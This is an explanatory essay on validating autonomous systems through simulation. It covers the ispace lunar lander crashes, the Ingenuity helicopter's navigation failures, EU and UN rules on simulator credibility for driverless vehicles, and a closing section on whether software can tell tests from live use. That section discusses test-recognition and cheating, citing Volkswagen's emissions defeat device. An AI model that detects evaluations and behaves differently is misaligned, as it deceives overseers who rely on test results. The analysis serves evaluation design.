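Suppose the estimated altitude is 8,000 metres, with a typical error of 200 metres for the estimate and 20 for the rangefinder. Over a plain, a reading of 8,150 metres gives $d = 150/201 = 0.75$, so the software accepts it and corrects the estimate. Past a three-kilometre rim, the rangefinder reads 11,000 metres, which gives $d = 3000/201 = 14.9$, and the software rejects the reading. A second later the lander has descended 50 metres, so the software predicts 7,950 metres and the rangefinder reads 10,950. The difference is still 3,000 metres, so the software rejects that reading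 too.

Many filters eventually recover from this because they keep increasing $\sigma_h$ until a reading corrects the estimate. In this example, the software would accept the rangefinder's readings again once $\sigma_h$ reached about 1,000 metres. ispace's description suggests that its software never started accepting them again.

The mistake in the example is leaving changes in the height of the ground out of $\sigma_h$, which covers only errors in the lander's calculated motion. Adding a terrain uncertainty of 1,500 metres would reduce $d$ to 2.0, and the software would accept the correct reading. But it would also accept readings from a broken rangefinder that were three kilometres too high. A better check would compare several readings in a row. Readings of 11,000, 10,950 and 10,900 metres fall at the lander's rate of descent, a pattern that a broken sensor is unlikely to produce. Engineers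 could also load a terrain map so that the software can account for the jump.

Removing the filter would be unwise. *Vision-Based Navigation for Mars Helicopters* (Delaune, 2021) describes an outdoor test of navigation software for a future helicopter, in which the rangefinder's laser hit a seven-metre street light. A filter of the same type rejected the reading, and the estimated motion was unaffected. The rangefinder had correctly measured the distance to the lamp, but the software needed the distance to the ground. Rejecting the reading worked because the lamp was out of the beam a moment later, whereas the floor of Atlas stayed three kilometres lower.

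### A crater instead of a plain

The lander was originally meant to land in Lacus Somniorum, a flat plain. Deccan Herald reports that ispace then chose Atlas, which is more than 80 kilometres wide, as a more interesting destination. The company made the change after the February 2021 critical design review, when a spacecraft's design is normally settled. Quartz reports that the decision came months before the December 2022 launch.

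On the approach to a plain, a three-kilometre jump in altitude almost certainly means a broken sensor, so the filter was reasonable for the original site. Changing the site made the filter dangerous, even though nobody altered the software. ispace says it ran numerous landing simulations, but they did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. Running more simulations without that terrain would not have revealed the problem.

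This crash is therefore weak evidence that simulation can't prepare a lander for the Moon. Orbiting spacecraft had already mapped the Moon's terrain, and the fault did not depend on fine details such as dust or the reflectivity of the soil. A crude simulation with a three-kilometre step in the ground would probably have exposed it. ispace needed a rule to repeat the tests whenever the landing site changed.

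### The second lander's rangefinder

Before the second attempt, Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the company had modified its software and carefully selected the approach to the landing site, according to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*. The lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025. This time the rangefinder delivered valid readings too late for the craft to slow down enough. Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, reports that the rangefinder supplied no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile (800 metres) above the ground.

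In its analysis, ispace (2025) blames the rangefinder's hardware and rules out the landing software, propulsion and power supply. The company found no sign that technicians had mounted the rangefinder at the wrong angle or that the lander had tilted abnormally. It concluded that the rangefinder had probably either deteriorated during the flight or never performed as well as expected.

ispace's published analysis doesn't establish whether the sensor was too weak from the start or deteriorated on the way to the Moon. If it was too weak from the start, a better test on Earth could have revealed the problem, for example by measuring dark, rough surfaces at long range. If it deteriorated during the flight, it would have passed a performance test before launch, and ispace would have needed to expose a copy to flight conditions before testing it.

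Resilience also carried a different model of rangefinder because the supplier had discontinued the first one, Ujiie said in a briefing reported by jatan.space. The old model had measured the Moon's surface correctly from several kilometres up, which is better evidence than any laboratory test, but that evidence did not apply to the replacement.

ispace announced that it would choose its landing sensors again, expand its testing and bring in outside reviewers. It expected the sensor and testing work to add up to 1.5 billion yen to the cost of its next two missions, or about $10 million according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2*.

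### Testing a Mars helicopter in pieces

Ingenuity weighed 1.8 kilograms and had to fly in air 1 to 2% as dense as Earth's. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so nobody could steer it from Earth. *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter* (Grip, Lam and colleagues) describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tested the design before launch. No single test could combine thin air, low gravity, realistic ground and enough room to fly, so they ran several tests that each reproduced some of these conditions.

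Engineers tested the helicopter in a vacuum chamber filled to Martian air density, where a motor pulled on a tether to offset the difference between Earth's gravity and that of Mars. The tether limited sideways travel to half a metre and also steadied the helicopter, which made the test easier than real flight. In another chamber test, about 900 small fans blew air at the rotors. To test navigation over longer distances, the engineers mounted the navigation sensors and computer on an ordinary six-rotor drone, flew it outdoors and compared the system's position estimates with precise satellite positioning.

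Only the simulator tested everything together. The paper shows 247 simulated flights with random variations in wind, air density, terrain, camera blur and computer delays. The helicopter touched down within its limits, but the engineers note that their wind data lacked rapid gusts and so understated how much it would tilt.

### Measuring speed from a moving picture

Like the lander, Ingenuity had an inertial measurement unit, but a small, cheap one whose errors built up quickly. The software corrected them 30 times a second using pictures from a downward-facing camera. It picked out small, high-contrast points such as the edges of pebbles, up to 28 in each of nine parts of the picture, and predicted from the inertial readings where those points should appear in later pictures. It then used the difference between the predicted and actual positions to find the error in the helicopter's estimated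 motion.

When the helicopter flies level over flat ground, its speed is roughly

$$v \approx \frac{h\,\alpha\,n}{\Delta t}$$

where $h$ is its height from the laser rangefinder, $\alpha$ the angle that one pixel covers, $n$ the number of pixels a point has moved and $\Delta t$ the time between pictures. According to Delaune, one pixel covered 3.6 thousandths of a radian, or 3.6 centimetres of ground from a height of 10 metres. If a point moves 3.7 pixels in a thirtieth of a second, the helicopter is travelling at about 4 metres per second.

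The method needs accurate times, a known distance to each point and enough points to follow. To save computing power, the software treated all the points as lying on flat ground, according to The Robot Report. If the camera is ten metres above the ground, points on a two-metre ridge are only eight metres away and appear to move 25% faster than the rest.

### One lost picture

On its sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, Ingenuity was nearing the end of a 150-metre leg when it began to tilt back and forth. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, traces this to the loss of a single picture about 54 seconds into the flight, which left every later picture with the wrong timestamp.

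A constant timing error does little harm in steady, level flight, because the software compares pictures with each other and their timestamps are all wrong by the same amount. The error matters when the motion changes. Suppose the timestamps are off by a thirtieth of a second, the interval between pictures, and the helicopter begins to tilt at 20 degrees per second. It turns two thirds of a degree in that time, which shifts the view by about three pixels. The software has matched the picture with the wrong moment, so it doesn't subtract the whole effect of the tilt. From 10 metres up, the leftover shift looks like 12 centimetres of sideways travel.

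The helicopter then tilts to correct a movement that never happened, and that tilt creates the next error. Ingenuity swung by more than 20 degrees and its power use spiked, but it landed safely about five metres from its target.

Grip credits several design choices for the helicopter's safe landing on flight 6. The engineers had built the flight controller to stay stable despite large errors, including errors in timing, and the motors and batteries could supply the extra power. The software also stopped using the camera about one metre above the ground. Grip and colleagues had set this cutoff partly in case the rotors blew dust in front of the sensors. On this flight it stopped the false corrections, and the helicopter levelled out before touching down.

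### Sand with too little to track

By January 2024 Ingenuity had reached steep sand ripples with few pebbles. Its chief engineer, Travis Brown, told SpaceNews that its navigation was "starting to struggle" on flight 70, though no more than on some earlier flights. On flight 71 the navigation problem triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter hit the ground moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times its design limit, without apparent damage.

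Flight 72, on 18 January, was a short vertical hop to determine the helicopter's location. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter climbed to 12 metres, began to descend after 19 seconds and ran short of trackable points about a second later. By 32 seconds it was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

Twelve seconds is a long time to rely mainly on a cheap inertial unit. If the estimated tilt is wrong by one degree, the software treats a small part of gravity as sideways acceleration, which on Mars is 0.065 metres per second squared. Over 12 seconds, this produces a speed error of 0.8 metres per second, above the landing gear's limit of 0.5. On flight 6, by contrast, the helicopter only had to do without the camera for the last metre or so.

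JPL thinks Ingenuity most likely hit the slope of a ripple while moving sideways and tipped so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped. But the investigators had limited data, and they told SpaceNews that the blades might have broken just before landing, because of fatigue or hidden damage from flight 71. They are more confident that poor navigation over bland terrain was the root cause, possibly made worse by the slopes.

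### Seventy-two flights from a design for five

Ingenuity's engineers knew about this weakness before it flew. In 2020, Brockers, Delaune and colleagues wrote in *Advanced Navigation for Future Mars Rotorcraft* that it could "only fly over benign, flat and level terrain". The project called for up to five flights in 30 days, and the camera system was more than good enough for those. The helicopter crashed after nearly three years, on ground its designers had never intended it to cross, so it's hard to call the crash a failure of the original tests.

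Delaune compared the design with what Ingenuity had done by December 2021:

| | Design | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flights | 5 | 16 |
| Height above ground | 5 m | 12 m |
| Distance in one flight | 300 m | 625 m |
| Longest flight | 90 s | 170 s |

The outdoor tests had also shown that pushing the navigation system beyond its normal limits would make its position estimate worse but leave the helicopter stable. This happened on flight 9, over the sharp slopes of an ancient lake bed. Ingenuity's position estimate was wrong by 38 metres after a 625-metre flight, but its speed estimate stayed accurate enough for smooth flying. Sand without texture was worse because it also affected the speed estimate.

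The margins in the controller, motors and batteries helped when the navigation data was briefly wrong. Strong landing gear probably saved the helicopter on flight 71, when the gear absorbed 25 times the sideways energy it was designed for. But extra stability and power could not correct the helicopter's estimate of its own speed. Avoiding the sand or improving the navigation software would have dealt with the cause, while sturdier legs could only have made another bad landing survivable.

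Unlike ispace's landers, Ingenuity could also start with something easy. Its first flight was a 40-second hover at three metres. The team could examine the data from each flight before attempting a longer or higher one, and flight 6 exposed a software fault without destroying the helicopter. Simulation and chamber tests only had to be good enough for the first hover, and later flights tested the rest. The long run of successes was still poor evidence that Ingenuity could fly safely over the ripples, since most of it came from ground with plenty of rocks.

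JPL has since worked on navigation for a larger Mars Science Helicopter. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) describes a method that no longer assumes flat ground, though it still needs visible features to track. In that mission concept, the helicopter would arrive in mid-air under a jetpack, and camera navigation would start as high as 12 kilometres above the surface. The helicopter would have to navigate that descent before making its first short hop.

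## When regulators accept simulation as evidence

ispace decided for itself whether its landing simulations were realistic enough. A company that wants to sell driverless vehicles in the European Union has to convince a government authority. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), it can use virtual tests as evidence if it shows that its simulator is credible for that purpose. A UN forum approved similar rules in June 2026, which could take effect in January 2027. The EU regulation contains no minimum accuracy for a simulator. The company proposes one and has to justify it.

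### What the EU and the UN have adopted

The EU regulation covers vehicles that drive themselves within a fixed area, along a fixed route or into a parking space. A manufacturer applies for type-approval, a certificate that covers every vehicle of the same design. Since 2022 the EU has allowed up to 1,500 vehicles of each type to be registered each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted this limit for automated valet parking, where vehicles move very slowly, but did not change how simulators are assessed.

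Vehicle law already allowed virtual tests. An older set of rules, *Conditions for the use of virtual testing methods*, requires makers to validate their mathematical models against the actual test conditions. Validation is harder for a driverless car because the simulator must also reproduce what the sensors measure and how other road users behave.

The UN rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The forum voted on two identical sets of rules. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, one falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals, and the other under a 1998 agreement without this mutual recognition. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement and voted for its version.

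After the vote on the 1958 version, the UN (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the agreement's members on 30 July. The regulation takes effect after six months, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object before then.

According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the maker's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and monitoring of vehicles in use. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed shortly before the vote, requires makers to document each simulator's purpose and limits.

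### From version control to error margins

The EU assessment begins with how the maker manages its simulator. The maker must store every version that produced data for certification and be able to trace each result to its version. If a simulation uses random numbers, the maker must be able to rerun it and get the same result. The maker must also show that the people who validate and use the simulator have the right training. The authority checks the maker's process for ensuring this, but may not substitute its own judgement of the staff's expertise.

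The maker then defines what the simulator is valid for. It lists the simulator's assumptions, its known limitations and the driving conditions it covers, and documents the real data behind the models. It also has to explain why the remaining difference between simulated and real results is acceptable for the test in question. The depth of the assessment depends on how much harm an error in the simulator could cause.

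The next step is verification, in which the maker checks that the program correctly calculates what its designers intended. The maker looks for coding mistakes, estimates numerical errors and varies the inputs to find which affect the results most. In validation, the maker compares simulated results with physical tests, using measures such as the detection rate or the moment braking begins. The maker chooses these measures and sets the level of agreement needed to pass.

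Finally, the maker estimates how uncertain the results are, given imperfect input data, model settings and modelling assumptions, and adds safety margins to allow for this uncertainty. The maker documents all of this in a "simulation handbook" for the authority, which may also run its own physical tests to check the simulator.

Siemens reports that it worked through each step with the Dutch vehicle authority and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), using automated valet parking as the example. The JRC has also published technical guidance on the assessment.

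### A simulated camera in the rain

Suppose a maker wants to use simulation to show that its shuttle, travelling at 50 km/h, will stop for a pedestrian crossing the road in the rain. The numbers in this example are invented. The maker limits its claim to daylight and moderate rain, and excludes spray from lorries.

To verify the code, it can compare the renderer with a known formula. In uniform rain, the contrast between a pedestrian and the background falls with distance $d$ as

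$$C(d) = C_0\, e^{-\beta d}$$

where $C_0$ is the contrast in dry air and $\beta$ describes how strongly the rain scatters light. If $\beta$ is 0.002 per metre, the contrast at 50 metres should be 90% of its dry value. A renderer that produces 80% has a bug. A renderer that produces 90% has passed verification, but real rain may scatter more light than the maker assumed, which only validation can reveal.

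The maker then varies the rain intensity, drop size and brightness. This might show that drops on the lens delay detection far more than rain in the air does. The maker would then need good measurements of how drops collect on the real lens and run off it.

For validation, engineers repeatedly drive the real shuttle towards a pedestrian dummy under sprinklers and record how far away the software first detects the dummy. The average is 31 metres, compared with 35 metres in simulation. The simulated distance is 13% longer, so the simulator would pass if the maker had decided beforehand to accept an error of up to 15%.

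The shuttle reacts after half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared on the wet road. At 50 km/h, or 13.89 metres per second, it needs

$$13.89 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.89^2}{2 \times 5} \approx 26.2 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. The uncorrected simulation suggests almost 9 metres to spare, and the real average leaves about 5. But detection distance varies from run to run, say with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Uncertainty about the drops adds 1.5 metres and uncertainty about the simulator's average error adds 1 metre. If these are independent, they combine to

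$$\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.7 \text{ metres}$$

Two standard deviations below the real average is 25.6 metres, which is too short a distance to stop in. The simulator met its accuracy target, but the maker can't claim that the shuttle will reliably stop from 50 km/h. If the maker limits the shuttle to 45 km/h in rain, the stopping distance falls to 21.9 metres, and the shuttle can stop in time even at three standard deviations below the average.

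This calculation assumes that detection distances follow a bell curve. But the dangerous runs may be those in which one large drop hides the pedestrian completely, and those runs would not fit the curve. Sprinkler drops also differ from real rain, and a dummy differs from a person in a wet, dark coat. The European Commission requires enough validation scenarios for the simulator to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". No finite set of tests can guarantee that. The daylight tests, for example, would provide little evidence about headlights reflected in a wet road at night.

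### Tests, audits and reports from the road

The authority cannot grant type-approval based on simulation alone. It must conduct or witness physical tests, such as one in which a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h. It tests collision avoidance on a track, and tests how the vehicle handles junctions, traffic signs and roadworks on real roads. It also chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune its software to known tests.

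These tests can expose a bad simulator if the authority compares their results with the simulated ones. But they don't have to include every kind of weather the vehicle will operate in. For untested conditions, the maker has to convince the authority in other ways, and simulation is an obvious choice. As with a robot arm, a few successful runs also provide little evidence about rare failures.

The audit examines the company rather than the vehicle. Makers need a safety management certificate, which is valid for up to three years, and must arrange regular independent audits of their internal processes. An audit might catch a mistake like ispace's late change of landing site.

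After approval, the maker must immediately report any collision that leaves someone needing medical care or causes serious damage. It has a month to report other serious problems, such as driving outside the approved conditions. Each year it must show that performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before approval. This yearly review is the most useful check on a simulator, because it compares predictions with what happened on the road.

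However, a maker might leave out failures that caused no harm. The regulation counts an incident as a critical event only if it involves a collision, so driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would not qualify. The maker would probably have to report that incident within a month only if it modified its vehicles to correct a significant new safety problem.

### Self-certification in the United States

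US makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but include no general test of how well software drives. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale, but it can investigate and seek a recall when a defect appears, as it did over how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars. The US voted for the UN rules, but they will not become federal law unless the government adopts them through its own rule-making process.

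The US approach lets companies gather real-world evidence sooner. Waymo's 300 million driverless miles are better evidence of how its cars behave in ordinary traffic than a simulation handbook could be. But road users bear the risk while that evidence accumulates. Waymo's recall filing also included no details of how it had tested its school-bus repair, whereas an EU authority would be entitled to the details of any simulation that a maker used as evidence. There is little evidence yet on whether this access prevents defects, partly because the EU has kept the number of driverless vehicles low.

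### The same software in four set-ups

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used a small indoor car to test how well results from different set-ups match reality. They ran two driving programs through the same courses. One was a network trained on real images to turn camera images into driving commands. The other used a lidar-type depth sensor to find obstacles and a separate planner to steer around them.

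Each program drove the real car and a simulated copy. In a third set-up, the real car moved around the room while the software received only simulated sensor data. In the fourth, called mixed reality, it received real sensor data with virtual objects added. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road. On the easy course, there were no failures in any set-up. These are the failures in the other tests:

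| Software and course | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

In simulation, the camera network performed very badly on a course that it could drive in reality, and competently in a room where it always failed in reality. The researchers also compared the paths using the Fréchet distance, which accounts for both shape and order. On the hard course, the camera network's simulated path differed from its real one by 3.25 metres, on a track four metres across. In mixed reality, the difference was 0.30 metres.

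The simulated car's left turns had a radius 45% too small. Using the real car naturally removed this error and closed the gap in movement. But the camera network failed every run on the hard course because it was still receiving rendered images. Mixed reality closed most of the gap in perception. In the obstacle tests, a standard measure of image similarity, on which 1 means identical, rose from 0.21 to 0.93, and the average lidar error fell by 64%. A large improvement was likely because most of each mixed image came from the real camera.

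Perception also caused the lidar program's failures. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs on the real car and all eight in simulation.

This matters for the EU assessment because it lets makers validate parts of a simulator separately. A maker that checked only the planner and the simulated car's movement would have found good agreement with reality, although the complete system failed half its real runs. The EU also defines "vehicle-in-the-loop" testing broadly, as a real vehicle combined with a virtual environment. That definition covers both of the mixed set-ups, which gave opposite results for the camera network on the hard course.

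With so few runs, the difference between two and four failures in eight could easily be chance. The simulator's images were also not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap. The researchers expect similar problems, though to a different degree, with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but they tested neither.

### What test engineers told researchers

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees judged a simulator's realism by its purpose, since one that is good enough for testing a planner may be useless for testing a camera. They considered perception especially hard to test, because shadows, lighting and sensor effects are hard to reproduce and perception errors carry over into planning and control. This agrees with the small-car experiment.

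One interviewee also said that engineers often have to compress or convert a network before it will run on a vehicle's computer, and that the converted version may behave differently. Better rendering can't solve this problem, because a simulation of the original network tests slightly different software from what the vehicle runs. Companies therefore repeat the simulation tests on the converted version.

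The interviewees combined requirements, measurements and mileage with engineering judgement to decide when they had tested enough, rather than relying on a single threshold. Some said that time and budgets also influenced the decision. Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine interviewees through their own contacts and did not inspect the companies' tests. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what engineers find difficult than of how common each practice is.

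### Who should set the threshold

The EU regulation sets many numerical requirements for the vehicle. For example, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for a small branch it could safely drive over. Regulators could also set a numerical requirement for the simulator, such as a maximum error in detection distance.

The main argument for a common threshold is consistency. Makers benefit from choosing a tolerance that their simulators can meet, and they know far more about those simulators than the authority does. Under the 1958 agreement, approval in one country also opens the market in others, so a maker could look for a lenient authority. A common threshold would limit this and make companies easier to compare. One interviewee complained that developers rarely publish comparable results.

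The argument against a fixed threshold is that the right number depends on the test. A 13% error in detection distance may not matter for a shuttle moving at walking pace, but it matters a lot at 50 km/h. Makers might also tune their simulators to the chosen measure. Some of the robot-arm simulators had correlations above 0.9 with reality but gave success rates dozens of percentage points too low, so they would have passed a threshold for correlation alone. A maker can account for such differences in its own justification, provided the authority has the expertise to challenge it.

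UNECE is working on guidance to harmonise how makers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the UN rules (*Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). According to an earlier UNECE draft, the guidance adds no new obligations, so it could recommend a threshold but not impose one.

A better rule would set the result the vehicle must achieve and let the maker choose the simulator's tolerance. A regulator could require the shuttle to stop in at least 99.9% of approaches, with a stated level of confidence, and count the simulator's uncertainty against the shuttle. A maker with a poor simulator would then have to lower the shuttle's speed or run more physical tests. Regulators would still have to choose the percentage, and the interviewees knew of no generally effective way to decide when an automated car is safe enough.

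## Whether a model can tell a test from live operation

Validating a simulator means showing that its results match real ones closely enough for a stated purpose. The software under test may still detect the remaining differences and behave differently because of them. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) argue in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that a test can in principle leave no such differences. An AI agent perceives its surroundings only as a stream of bits, so it cannot tell a test from live operation if the tester supplies the same bits it would receive in live operation.

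### The same bits in a test and in use

Kovarik and colleagues study games between AI agents that can simulate each other. An agent that might be in a simulation has a reason to cooperate, because the real opponent may be watching. This argument holds only if the agent can't recognise the simulation. The researchers consider the objection that a conscious being could always tell. They reply that engineers know how an AI agent runs on a computer, and that nothing important about this changes when the computer also simulates the agent's surroundings. Many simple agents already can't tell tests from deployment.

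Such an agent could know how many copies of it are running, and why, without knowing which copy it is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty.

The researchers are less sure that the argument works in practice. In their easy example, two donors each submit a program that receives a list of numbers and outputs a donation of up to $100,000. A trusted third party runs the programs several times and pays out only the result of the last run. The researchers are confident that no program could tell the real run from the others. But if the programs had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues find it plausible that the difficulty rises sharply with the amount of interaction. A capable agent might also run a randomly chosen experiment that exposes the simulation.

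A robot interacts with its surroundings far more than a banking program does. Once its commands differ from those in a recording, its sensor input has to be fabricated, and the input from each sensor has to be consistent with the rest. If a car brakes lightly, the horizon should shift in the camera image, the accelerometer readings should match that shift, and the car behind should get closer. One camera at 30 frames per second delivers about 187 million numbers a second. An agent checking for errors would need to find only one wrong number to tell that the input was fabricated, although a network that isn't checking may respond normally to many of them.

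### One live run in a thousand

Suppose a developer runs the software 999 times in tests for every live run, and the input is indistinguishable across all of them. That is roughly the ratio of simulated to real miles reported for Waymo in 2019. If every run counts equally, any given run has a 0.1% chance of being live.

The philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* defends a principle that supports this count. Someone who learns that he has an exact duplicate should think it equally likely that he is the original or the duplicate. Applied to a thousand runs, the principle gives each one a probability of 0.1%. Weatherson's *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* (2005) rejects it, arguing that such principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. On his view, a copy can be unsure which one it is without knowing that the chances are equal, so the count alone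 doesn't settle what it should believe.

*Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) applies a related puzzle, the Sleeping Beauty problem, to AI. An experimenter puts a woman to sleep and tosses a coin. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier awakening. "Thirders" hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because in the long run a third of awakenings follow heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake and has learned nothing new.

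Both camps can accept the 0.1% if the number of runs is fixed and known, but they disagree if it is uncertain. Suppose a developer tosses a coin to decide whether to run 999 tests or none, then does one live run either way. A halfer still gives "no tests" a 50% probability, so the chance that the current run is live is 50.05%. A thirder counts two live runs among the 1,001 runs in the two outcomes combined, and gets about 0.2%.

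Kovarik and colleagues avoid most of this dispute. In their game, each run first starts another simulation with probability $p$, and the agent sees how many simulations lie below its own before it acts. Thirders and most halfers then agree that the agent's chance of being in the real game is $1-p$, which is again 0.1% when $p = 0.999$.

A 0.1% chance of being live does not justify careless driving, because the same policy also runs in every live copy. If a fleet meets a certain kind of doubtful gap in traffic a million times a year, a policy that takes the risk "because this is probably a test" takes it a million times on real roads. Let $q$ be the chance that a run is live, $h$ the expected harm that braking prevents and $c$ the cost of the delay. If only real outcomes count, as Kovarik and colleagues assume, braking is worthwhile when

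$$q\,h > q\,c$$

and $q$ cancels. It doesn't cancel if simulated outcomes also count. A training scheme that rewards speed in simulation but barely penalises simulated collisions gives a policy 999 reasons to hurry for every reason to be careful. Developers therefore need to penalise a simulated collision as heavily as a real one.

Conitzer's car version of Sleeping Beauty shows how beliefs and decisions are related. An emergency system intervenes only in dangerous situations and keeps no record of them. Half the cars have careful drivers, who get into one such situation, and half have careless drivers, who get into two. With invented numbers, braking hard gains 1 point each time with a careless driver and loses 1.5 with a careful one. Across 100 cars of each kind, always braking hard gains 200 points and loses 150, so it is better than never braking hard.

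A system with the thirder's belief calculates $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1.5 = 0.17$ and brakes hard. If a system with the halfer's belief considers only the present situation, it gets $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.5 = -0.25$ and wrongly does not brake hard. But if it takes into account that it will make the same choice twice in a careless driver's car, it gets $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.5 = 0.25$ and brakes hard. Conitzer suggests that for practical design the theory of belief may not matter, provided the designer pairs it with the right decision theory, but he notes that the halfer's pairing can lead to certain losses in a slightly broader class of problems.

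### How far a test result carries over

A developer doesn't have to settle what a copy should believe to benefit from a test that is hard to recognise. Such a test limits how much the failure rate can change in use. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in a test and $Q(x)$ its probability in live use, where $x$ can be the whole sensor stream of a run. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the software responds wrongly to $x$, which is the same in both cases because the copies are identical. The failure rates are

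$$R_{\text{test}} = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x), \qquad R_{\text{live}} = \sum_x Q(x)\,f(x)$$

The difference between them is greatest if the software fails on every input that is more common in use and on no others, so

$$R_{\text{live}} - R_{\text{test}} \;\le \sum_{x:\,Q(x)>P(x)} \big(Q(x)-P(x)\big) = \text{TV}(P,Q)$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no input occurs in both. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives this inequality as a standard result.

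The same distance determines how well anything can recognise a test. Suppose a detector receives one input, which is equally likely to come from a test or from live use. Its best strategy is to choose whichever source produces that input more often. Its accuracy is then

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \max\big(P(x), Q(x)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV})$$

If the best possible detector is right 55% of the time, the distance is $2 \times 0.55 - 1 = 0.10$. A policy that fails 1% of its tests can then fail at most 11% of the time in use.

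Software can fail much more often in live operation than in testing even when the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose it fails only when the sun is low, which is the case in 1% of test inputs and 11% of live ones. A detector that answers "live" in low sun and "test" otherwise is right for 11% of live inputs and 99% of test inputs, or 55% overall if there are equal numbers of each. Even a detector built with perfect knowledge of both distributions does little better than chance, yet the software fails eleven times as often in live operation.

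To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1.1%, the distance would have to be 0.001 and the best detector's accuracy 50.05%. Distinguishing that accuracy from guessing would take about four million trials. Even then, the developer would have tested only one detector, and the guarantee depends on the best possible one.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a way to estimate the distance directly. It sorts inputs into fixed categories, adds up the differences in frequency between tests and use, and halves the total. For example:

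| Conditions | Share of tests | Share of live use |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 60% | 50% |
| Dry, night | 25% | 28% |
| Wet, day | 10% | 14% |
| Wet, night | 5% | 8% |

The differences add up to 20 percentage points, which gives a distance of 0.10. But this estimate misses any difference within a category. If every wet scene in the tests has badly rendered raindrops, the true distance is larger, and the 11% guarantee no longer holds.

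Longer observation also makes a test easier to recognise. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proves that the distance for $N$ independent observations is at most $N$ times the distance for one. If the distance is 0.0001 per frame, the limit is 0.003 after one second of video at 30 frames per second. After ten minutes the limit is 1.8, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. Successive video frames aren't independent, so this is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that a brief test is easier to disguise than a long one.

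### Accident, cheating and suspicion

The bound holds whatever causes the difference in behaviour, but the remedy depends on the cause. In most of the failures described so far, test conditions differed from real ones, but the software did not recognise the difference as a sign of a test. ispace's lander followed the same rule in simulation and above the Moon, and crashed because the simulations had left out the crater rim.

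*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) models inputs that trigger different behaviour and are rarer in tests than in use. If these inputs have frequency $\varepsilon$ in tests and $\delta$ in use, and they raise the failure rate by $L$, the overall failure rate is $(\delta - \varepsilon)L$ higher in use. For example, a trigger might occur once in 1,000 inputs in use but only once in 100,000 in tests. A test of 10,000 inputs would then have about a 90% chance of not including it.

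Volkswagen deliberately built test recognition into some of its diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software could detect an official emissions test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. In the laboratory test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel hardly moves. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

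With a detector this reliable, the distance is close to 1, so a perfect laboratory result guaranteed nothing about performance on the road, and repeating the test would not have helped. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. A maker of driverless cars could cheat in a similar way if it knew the test course in advance. The EU's rules make this harder by letting the authority vary the tests, and the yearly comparison with road performance might expose the cheating.

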